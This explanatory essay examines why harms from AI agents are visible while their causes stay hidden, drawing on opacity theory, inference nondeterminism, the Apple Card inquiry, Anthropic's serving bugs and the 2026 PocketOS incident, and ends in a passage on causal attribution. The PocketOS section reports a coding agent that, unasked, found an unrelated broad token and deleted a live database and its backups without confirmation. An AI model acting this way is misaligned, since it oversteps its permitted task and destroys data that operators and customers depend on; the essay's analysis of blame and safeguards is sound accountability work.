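# Black-box opacity in AI systems: why a harm can be visible while its cause stays hidden

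## What is a black box, and what are the parts of an AI agent?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but not the process that connects them. Writers on law and technology have applied the term to credit scores, search engines and banks. It also fits AI agents, systems in which a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) can read files, send messages and run programs as well as answer questions. Agents add another difficulty because their behavior depends on several separate parts, often from different companies.

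Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send the latest budget to the project group, and the agent emails a confidential salary budget to forty outside contractors. The harm is easy to see because the sent folder shows the attachment and all forty addresses. The cause is harder to identify. The firm may have two project groups, and the employee did not say which. Or the request may have been clear and the model picked the wrong group anyway. An add-on that looks up contacts may have returned the contractors' list under the staff list's name. The permissions may also be at fault, since whoever set up the agent let it email outsiders without asking anyone first. More than one of these could be true at once, and the sent email would look the same in every case.

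### Pasquale's two meanings and three strategies

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015), a law professor's study of internet and finance companies, uses "black box" in two senses. One is a flight recorder or similar device that logs data aboard a vehicle. The other is a sealed mechanism whose inputs and outputs are visible to people outside it, though they "cannot tell how one becomes the other". Pasquale wanted both meanings because companies and governments record people's lives in increasing detail, while those people have little idea where the records go or how they affect them.

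From here on, "black box" always has the second meaning, the sealed mechanism. An agent's equivalent of the flight recorder is its trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. An agent can be a black box in both senses at once. Its operator may have a log of every message and command and still not know why the budget went to those forty addresses.

Being unable to explain a mechanism is not always a problem. Pasquale notes that few drivers understand their engines, but they can judge well enough whether the car got them there safely, whereas a person with a bad credit score has no comparable way to check whether the score was right. The misdirected budget falls between these two cases. As with the car, anyone can judge that the result was bad, but preventing the next one requires some idea of why it happened.

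The credit score is one of Pasquale's main examples. A bad score, he writes, may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never understand exactly how the scorer arrived at it. He names three strategies that keep such boxes closed:

- Real secrecy puts a barrier between the hidden content and people without authorised access, as a locked door or an email password does.
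- Legal secrecy obliges the people who know something to keep it to themselves. A bank employee may not tell friends what is in a customer's account.
- Obfuscation is deliberate concealment once secrecy has broken down. Pasquale's example is a firm that answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents.

The credit score is most clearly a case of legal secrecy. In *The Credit Scoring Conundrum*, Pasquale describes the formula as a trade secret, immune from scrutiny (he also gives a lower figure there for the cost of a bad score, tens of thousands of dollars). A scoring company could also use the other two strategies, by keeping its code on servers that outsiders cannot reach and by answering a regulator's demand with so much documentation that nobody ever finds the formula.

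In all these cases, somebody could explain the process but does not. Pasquale therefore defines opacity, his general term for the result, as "remediable incomprehensibility". He thinks the remedy requires more than disclosure, because financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated, and he calls transparency only "an interim step on the road to intelligibility". People disagree about whether his definition covers neural networks, which their own makers can fail to understand even when nobody is hiding anything.

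### The parts of an agent

Engineers divide agents into parts in different ways. Much of the recent literature takes its examples from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves and connect to their email, files and chat accounts. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five components. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, including the host computer's operating system. A coarser division is enough for tracing a harm.

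| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained neural network that produces text and proposes actions | A large AI company |
| Framework (also "harness" or "scaffold") | The software that runs the loop, assembles what the model reads and carries out its tool calls | The company selling the agent, or an open-source project |
| Skill | An add-on that gives the agent instructions or code for a kind of task | Often a third party |
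| Permissions | What the agent's accounts, access tokens and settings allow it to do | The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up the agent and runs it |
| Context | Everything the model reads before its next output, including instructions, files, memory and tool results | All of the above, plus the user and whoever wrote the files |

Permissions are the least visible item on the list. Jamshidi and colleagues make them precise by treating an agent's privilege as a function of the set of credentials it can reach, *C*, and the set of actions it can execute, *A*. Their score is α|*C*| + β log(|*A*| + 1), where α and β are weights. Each further credential adds a fixed amount, and each further action adds a little less than the one before. The exact formula is a modelling choice and matters little here, but it is useful to consider credentials and actions together. To send the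 budget, the agent needed both a login to the firm's mail account and a tool that sends mail, and removing either one would have kept the file inside the firm.

### One turn of the loop

An agent works by running its model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and OpenClaw's documentation, *Agent loop*, describes a similar one. A turn begins with the user's message and ends with the agent's reply. In between, the following steps may repeat many times.

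1. The framework assembles the context. In Codex this includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, any instructions the operator has added, and a note on the folder it is working in. OpenClaw also inserts material from the installed skills. In Codex the user's message comes at the end, so the employee's one sentence about the budget would arrive after a good deal of text the employee never saw.
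2. The model reads all this and produces one of two things, a reply to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment. The model has no means of sending an email itself.
3. The framework checks the call. OpenClaw compares the arguments with the format the tool expects, and it lets plugins block a call before it runs. Codex can require the user's approval for certain shell commands (commands typed to the operating system).
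4. If the call passes, the framework executes it and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context, and the cycle starts again. It stops when the model produces a message for the user in place of another tool call.

Bolin says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far. Late in a long task, the model may therefore be reading something different from what anyone wrote at the start.

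Sending the budget would probably take at least three passes: one to look up the project group, one to find the file, and one to send the email. If the lookup returned the contractors' list, the wrong addresses entered the context on the first pass, and every later step was correct given that context. The harm becomes visible in the email, two steps after the mistake. A format check would not have caught the error, because a contractor's address is also well-formed.

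The framework doesn't fully control some calls, by design. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a command can access. Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only that tool. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning and the harness handles everything else. This correctly describes which part executes what, but it is less helpful for finding causes. The harness also selects the material the model reasons about, so a poor choice of recipients can begin there. Jamshidi and colleagues similarly treat the model as the only probabilistic part of OpenClaw and everything else as deterministic. That seems fair for the software, but the data it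 fetches, such as a contact list or a web page, can change from one day to the next without any randomness in the code.

### Who supplies what

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all ran on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Only those three companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The other developers relied on models from outside companies, which they could not inspect.

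An agent's framework is often not tied to one model. Nine of the 30 agents, all of them business products, let the customer choose among models from different providers. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex framework is also not tied to any particular language model. A product's name therefore does not establish whose model was running when something went wrong. Add-ons further increase the number of components that could be involved. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, and Jin and colleagues report more than 5,700 third-party skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue.

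Two products from the index show how much control over an agent's parts can vary. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model and the framework and can see the setting in which the agent runs. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, uses OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's framework, while the customer fills in the prompt templates and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business user, in which neither side can fully control or see the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot look inside the model. If a Breeze agent sent out the salary budget, at least three organisations would have been involved (OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer), not counting the maker of the contacts add-on. Even with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI has limited control over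 what happens when the agent uses an outside tool.

### What happened, what caused it, and who should answer for it

These are three separate questions, and discussions of AI incidents often run them together.

Establishing what happened means finding out which file went to which addresses, when, and from which account. In the budget case, the sent folder shows most of this. Other cases are harder because several parties hold the evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, developers and the applications that use a model's output, and that no single actor sees all of them.

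*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies possible causes in the system's design, influences from its context and the cognitive demands of the task. One incident can involve all three. For example, the agent may have no approval step for outside email, its context may include two contact lists with easily confused names, and an ambiguous request may require it to judge which group the employee meant. To tell which factors mattered, investigators need activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools, according to the paper, and the sent folder contains very little of this.

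Official definitions can combine an event with its cause, as several compared by Sidhu and colleagues show. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, and the OECD defines an AI incident in nearly the same words. Under definitions like these, nobody can say that an incident has occurred without taking some view of its cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts an alleged harm in which an AI system is "implicated", which leaves the cause open. That is a more workable starting point for a black box, though it also includes cases where the AI turns out to have had nothing to do with the harm. Another scheme that Sidhu and colleagues review, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the uncertainty by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

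Deciding which person or organisation should answer for a harm takes more than facts. It also takes a rule or norm, such as a contract, a statute or a shared sense of what a careful operator would have done. Jin and colleagues discuss a case almost identical to the budget email, in which an agent asked to send a project update includes confidential material or writes to the wrong group. In their view, it can be hard to tell whether to blame an imprecise request, the way the agent planned the task, a plugin or the system's settings. Those are four possible causes, but the parties who could apologise or pay compensation are the employee, the model's developer, the plugin's author and the operator. Matching these parties to the causes takes a further argument.

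The cause of a harm and the responsibility for it can be settled separately. Investigators might prove that the contacts add-on returned the wrong list, and the firm could still argue for months over whether the add-on's author is responsible or the operator who installed it without testing it. If the firm's contract with its client makes the firm liable for anything sent from its mail account, the firm is responsible for the email whether or not anyone finds out why the agent picked that list.

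## What keeps the process between input and output hidden?

The firm that emailed its salary budget to forty contractors might fail to learn the cause for different reasons. The author of the contacts add-on may refuse to show the code. The firm may have the code and the agent's full trace, but nobody on staff who can read them. Or experts may read everything and still find nothing in the model that looks like a reason.

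### Secrecy, lack of skill, and learning

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates these cases in a study of systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. The first is intentional secrecy by companies and states, which also covers Pasquale's three strategies. The second is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so most borrowers would not understand a scoring program even if it were published. The third, which can be called "learned opacity", comes from machine learning itself. A learning algorithm adjusts a very large number of values until the outputs fit the training data, and nothing in that procedure makes the values correspond to the steps in which people reason.

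A court order or a leak can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill. These remedies do little about learned opacity, because even an expert with full access sees the same numbers as the people who built the model.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity more exactly. A process is epistemically opaque to an observer *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know, at *t*, all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

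On this definition, an agent is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. The budget email may be opaque to the employee on Monday but no longer opaque on Wednesday to an engineer who has read the trace and found the wrong list in the lookup result.

Opacity also depends on which elements count as "relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Similarly, if the add-on returned the contractors' list, the engineer can explain the email without following any of the calculations inside the model. If the add-on returned both lists, correctly labelled, and the model chose the wrong one, the relevant elements are inside the model.

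### Why published weights explain so little

A made-up credit score might start at 600, add 2 points for each year of credit history and subtract 40 for each missed payment. A borrower with three missed payments would lose 120 points. The number 40 is a weight, and because it applies only to missed payments, it gives the borrower a reason they can understand and dispute.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output becomes an input to many units in the next layer. After a few layers, a weight multiplies a value that mixes thousands of earlier values, rather than a recognizable quantity such as missed payments, and its effect on the answer depends on most of the other weights. The same weight may help the network choose an email recipient and conjugate a French verb.

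Publishing a model's weights therefore ends the secrecy but not the learned opacity. Devstral-2, a model for programming tasks, has 123 billion weights that anyone may download. Even someone who read them all, which would take about 3,900 years at one per second, would find no single number that means "the employee wanted the staff list". Researchers who look inside a model search for patterns spread across many values.

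### The same request can end differently

Even a complete description of the model would not always determine what it does next. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each possible next token *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model is about to name a recipient list, with a score of 2 for "staff", 1 for "contractors", and a negligible probability for anything else. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At *T* = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. An agent that made this choice a hundred times at *T* = 1 would write to the contractors about 27 times, even though the model, request and contact lists were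 the same each time.

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so every run ought to be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services still give varying answers. Computers round their results, and a sum of rounded numbers can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. According to a passage that the programmer Willison quotes from Thinking Machines, answers vary mainly because the load on the servers keeps changing. If two recipients were nearly tied, which one got the budget could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

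Thinking Machines sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). After engineers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tracks the underlying probabilities and finds that they hardly move when they are close to 0 or 1 and move most between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain.

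Agents enlarge small differences because each step feeds the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the tasks it both succeeded and failed with the same settings. The strongest model in the study was more consistent but still had mixed results on about 27% of tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still lists batching among the reasons a single run may succeed or fail by chance.

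### Is the incomprehensibility remediable?

Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility." This definition fits secrecy and lack of skill well, because in both cases somebody already understands what others do not. In a note, he distinguishes opacity from what cannot be made known, which he calls mystery. He also argues that secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies, since the engineers behind a search engine at least work with a closed body of data.

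Learned opacity does not fit either category well. A court can order a company to hand over what it knows, but not an explanation that nobody has. Yet "mystery" seems too strong, because the network's owner can see every number in it, change one input at a time and watch what happens. Humphreys similarly concedes that the opacity between a simulation's model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations. So even opacity that he calls essential may depend on the methods people have at the time. Research can probably remedy learned opacity in part, but not on demand, which is little help to a firm that needs to know by Friday why the email went out.

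Pasquale's remark about closed systems is also dated, because an AI office agent reads contact lists, incoming mail and web pages that its maker has never seen.

### Kroll: inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that calling computer systems mysterious excuses the people responsible for them too easily. People design a system for a purpose and judge it good enough to use, so they must have reasons that others can examine. He describes two ways to do this without tracing the system's internal workings. *Intensional* understanding starts from the design, including its goals, its requirements and the alternatives the designers rejected. *Extensional* understanding starts from the system's behaviour, using tests and audits of inputs, outputs and outcomes.

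Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanistically, but argues that nobody has to deploy one without testing it well enough to know what it is fit for. He calls deploying a system without such testing "malpractice". He points to aviation, where engineers begin with properties that must always hold. For example, if a pilot's control must always move a surface on the wing, they fit several actuators in case one fails.

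This is right for most of an agent. The operator could have required a person's approval for any attachment going outside the firm, and if there was no such rule, somebody left it out. The framework can enforce that rule whatever the model does, and people can check it without understanding the model's weights.

Kroll's argument is weaker when applied to the model. Testing whether a system is fit for its purpose requires a purpose narrow enough to test, but the same language model may handle both budgets and legal drafts. Its developer doesn't have a readable version of it either. Releasing a model that nobody fully understands, instead of releasing nothing comparable, is a real choice, but it differs from a lender's decision to hide a formula. Kroll is also more interested in governing a system than in explaining each thing it does. A firm with excellent test records might know that its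 agent picks the wrong group once in 2,000 emails and still not know why it did so this time.

He also writes that any system, even one that needs randomness, can be built to be reproducible. The 1,000 matching completions in the work on batching support this, at least for a single call to a model. But a perfectly reproducible model would choose the contractors again, and no one would be closer to knowing why.

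### Rudin: use a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin would avoid this opacity in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models instead, which have a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules.

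Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors to help US courts predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She reports that three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict this equally well. The simpler model would also have fewer inputs where an error could go unnoticed. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

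Rudin distrusts the usual alternative, which is to explain the black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the rest. Worse, it can produce the same answers in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores using race as one factor, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Kroll cites the same investigation as a useful audit because it showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Both can be right, since the investigation showed an unequal outcome but its imitation model could not establish how COMPAS produced it.

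Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and convictions. Language models have to handle less structured input, such as an employee's ambiguous sentence, and none of the leading ones is interpretable in her sense. She argues that designers can build some interpretability even into image recognition without losing accuracy, so this may also be possible for language models. For now, her advice applies best to how a firm uses a language model. The firm can let the model draft the email and let a short, readable rule decide who may receive salary files. It can also keep the model out of decisions, such as granting credit, where a readable score would do.

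### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder replied that the same kind of thing had happened to him and his wife. Many people concluded that a black-box algorithm was discriminating against women.

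The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the credit limits. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of several thousand pages of records, interviews with complainants, and a regression analysis covering nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Analysts use regression to estimate whether a gap between two groups remains among people with similar credit characteristics. The Department found that similar men and women had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or resulting from a neutral-looking policy.

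It also asked the bank about each person who had complained to it. In every case the bank could name the factors behind the decision, such as income, debt, credit score or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

So the process was hidden from the customers but not from the bank or, after the inquiry, from the regulator. Learned opacity had little to do with this, and the case fits Kroll's argument almost perfectly. The law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, and the bank had not prepared to give reasons to people who were surprised by a low limit.

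The finding deserves some trust, since the Department had the lender's own data and the legal power to ask questions. But the published report contains no regression coefficients or margins of error, so outsiders cannot check the analysis and must rely on the regulator, much as customers had to rely on the bank. Comparing people with similar credit histories also leaves open whether those histories result from past discrimination, a point the Department itself raises. And the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints. That does not show that the original limits were unlawful, but the report never fully explains why the bank changed them if they were sound.

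People sometimes confuse this case with a later penalty from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, which concerns misleading information about instalment plans and refunds on the card, not credit limits.

### Anthropic's faulty servers

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. They could see the bad answers but could not tell whether the company had changed the model, their own requests were at fault, or they had just been unlucky. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that engineers had found the root causes, and the technical account followed five days later.

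Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the model:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
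- A faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip, sometimes made the most probable token vanish from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking it, and engineers removed the workaround in the belief that they had fixed the underlying problem.

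The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, including those that would have helped them reproduce the faults.

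The hidden process was ordinary software on servers that users could not inspect, and understanding it did not require interpreting any model weights. It was also hidden from Anthropic for several weeks, although the company owned all the relevant code. Burrell's three forms of opacity don't quite cover a case where competent people with full access are slow to understand a complicated system they wrote. Humphreys's definition does, because it allows a process that is opaque to its makers in August to become clear to them in September.

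The evidence for the three causes is uneven, and all of it comes from Anthropic, whose product failed. For the compiler fault, Anthropic confirmed an effect on the model Haiku 3.5 and gave the compiler's engineers a small program that reproduced the error. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand. The bugs are enough to explain many of the complaints, but no outsider can confirm that they explain all of them.

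Seven months later, users made very similar complaints, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces to the framework rather than the servers. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from long-idle sessions, and a new instruction to write briefly had made the model's code worse. The two episodes looked much the same to users, so the symptoms alone could not have shown which layer was at fault.

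### Who can see what

The table gives the usual position of each party when an agent causes harm. One company may be several of these parties, as Anthropic is with Claude Code. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can also see the weights and the serving software, which otherwise only the provider can see.

| Party | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
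| Injured outsider | The harmful result, such as the email, and anything the others disclose | The original request, the trace, and which model or skills were involved |
| Operator | The agent's settings, permissions and installed skills, and the trace if logging was on | The weights of a closed model, faults on the provider's servers, and unannounced changes to a hosted framework |
| Skill author | The skill's own code and instructions, and any requests that reach the author's servers | The rest of the context, and what the model did with the skill's output |
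| Framework maker | The framework's code and history of changes, and usage data if it hosts the agent | Runs on a customer's own machines, and the inside of another company's model |
| Model provider | The weights, the serving software, and the text that reaches its servers, within privacy limits | Events in the operator's systems that the framework did not report back, and a readable reason for a particular choice |

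## What does it mean to say that one part of an agent caused the harm?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Within days the founder and the hosting company had both published detailed accounts, including the exact deletion command. The accounts agree on most of the events, but people still disagreed about what had caused the loss, because knowing every step doesn't settle which one to call the cause.

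### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes before customers see them. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it needed for its task.
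2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage.
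4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's servers accepted the token and carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. The whole thing took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database that customers were using. The recent backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

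The loss was temporary. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced in a post that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane.

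Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The same request made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to both.

The two accounts contradict each other about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that already existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, and says this token had the widest access available. He also concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane may still be right about operations because, apart from a login system for third-party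 apps, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token created to manage the production system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, and Futurism considers Crane's account not fully reliable because it relies on the agent's self-diagnosis. The request and the deletion are certain without the agent's answer, but the idea that it mistook a production volume for a staging one comes largely from that answer.

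### Whom people blamed

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and he blamed Railway even more because its design exposed every customer. He deferred the question of the model's responsibility. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token had called an old endpoint that lacked the delay. His account mentions the customer's agent first and Railway's own omission second.

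Others blamed Crane. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, accepts that Railway's backups and Cursor's record were part of the problem, but mostly blames the founder for letting an agent work unsupervised with a powerful token within reach. She calls this vibe coding, which means accepting an AI's output without reviewing it. The label is only partly fair, since PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent and had given it a task in staging. But Crane's post doesn't mention anyone checking the agent's commands, and on that point her criticism stands. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's support forum, users faulted both the key left in a random file and the lack of keys with limited powers. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent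 had found the access by itself, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society.

Cursor and Anthropic seem to have stayed out of the argument, at least at first. In late April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

Two public databases of AI incidents describe the case differently. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* says that a Cursor agent "reportedly" deleted the data using a broadly scoped token, but does not say whether the agent or the token caused the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry whose text is marked as AI-generated, says that the agent's autonomous decision directly caused the harm and does not mention the token's powers or the missing confirmation.

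### The but-for test

The simplest way to check such claims is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. This is called the but-for test, and courts use their own version of it. Applying the test requires specifying what would have taken the factor's place. "Without the model" is a poor description of an alternative, because an agent with no model does nothing.

The answer also depends on which harm we mean. The deletion took nine seconds, but the outage lasted from Friday until Railway restored the data. The permanent loss of three months of records, which Crane feared when he wrote his post, never happened.

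| Factor | What might have been different | Would the deletion have happened? | Would the long outage have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model asks the user about the credential mismatch | No | No |
| Framework | Cursor holds the command until a person approves it | Only if the person approved it | Only if the person approved it |
| Token | The token can change domains and nothing else | No, unless the agent found another one | No, unless the agent found another one |
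| Missing confirmation step | Railway emails a person before deleting a volume | Only if the person agreed | Only if the person agreed |
| Backup design | Recent backups survive the deletion and the customer can restore them | Yes | No, or a much shorter one |

So the first four factors pass for both harms, give or take a careless click, and the backup design passes for the outage alone.

Two of these answers depend on details. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's user forum about a different incident, explains that Cursor runs destructive commands without confirmation if the user has turned on a setting called Auto-Run. Crane does not say whether it was on. If it was, the missing approval was partly PocketOS's choice. The confirmation step also has to be one that an agent cannot complete by itself, which is what Crane asks for. If Railway had only required the request to include the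 words "confirm: yes", the agent could have added them.

The list could be longer. The deletion would not have happened if Crane had kept the token somewhere else, or if the login details in staging had been right. Railway's response time also passes the test for the outage. Crane wrote that he alerted Cooper within ten minutes and was still waiting for an answer about recovery more than 30 hours later. The restoration itself took half an hour, so on those figures most of the outage was spent waiting.

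The test is still useful because it rules out factors that weren't necessary for the harm and shows each party what it could have changed. Railway needed only its own half of the facts to see that a delay would have helped. But when several factors are each necessary, they all pass and the test can't rank them, so Crane, Cooper and Boran could each cite it correctly while blaming someone different.

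### A measure of how much each party contributed

One response is to replace the yes-or-no test with a number. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm ω as

κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here τ (tau) is the agent's trajectory, the sequence of its situations and actions. τ₋ₚ is the same trajectory with *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised and other things held fixed where that makes sense. κ (kappa) is the difference that *p* made to the probability of the harm. A separate list matches each technical component to the party that built, deployed or maintains it. For PocketOS, the list might match the model to Anthropic, the framework to Cursor's maker, the deletion route and backups to Railway, and the file containing the token to PocketOS.

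Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor", meaning that it describes the evidence an investigator should look for but can't be read directly from a log. If τ is a complete record of what happened, it already includes the harm, so the probability of harm is 1. The probability can be a value such as 0.1 only if τ describes the situation just before some uncertain step, such as the model's choice of a command.

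The three examples below use invented numbers and do not come from the paper.

Three factors can all be necessary for the same harm. For example, a model tries to delete a production database in 10% of runs, and the deletion succeeds only because the token is too broad and there is no confirmation step. The probability of harm is 0.1. Correcting the model's decision, narrowing the token or adding a confirmation step would each reduce it to 0, so κ is 0.1 for each factor. The three values add up to 0.3, three times the probability of the harm. κ measures what each fix would achieve, but it doesn't divide one harm into shares.

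Shapley values do divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s for sharing out the winnings of a group whose members contribute jointly. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of harm when only the factors in the set *S* are present, and let *n* be the number of factors. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

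where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors. In words, add the factors one at a time in every possible order, note how much the probability rises when factor *i* arrives, and take the average. Three factors can arrive in six orders. The probability stays at 0 until the last one arrives and then jumps to 0.1. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 × 0.1, or about 0.033, and the total is 0.1.

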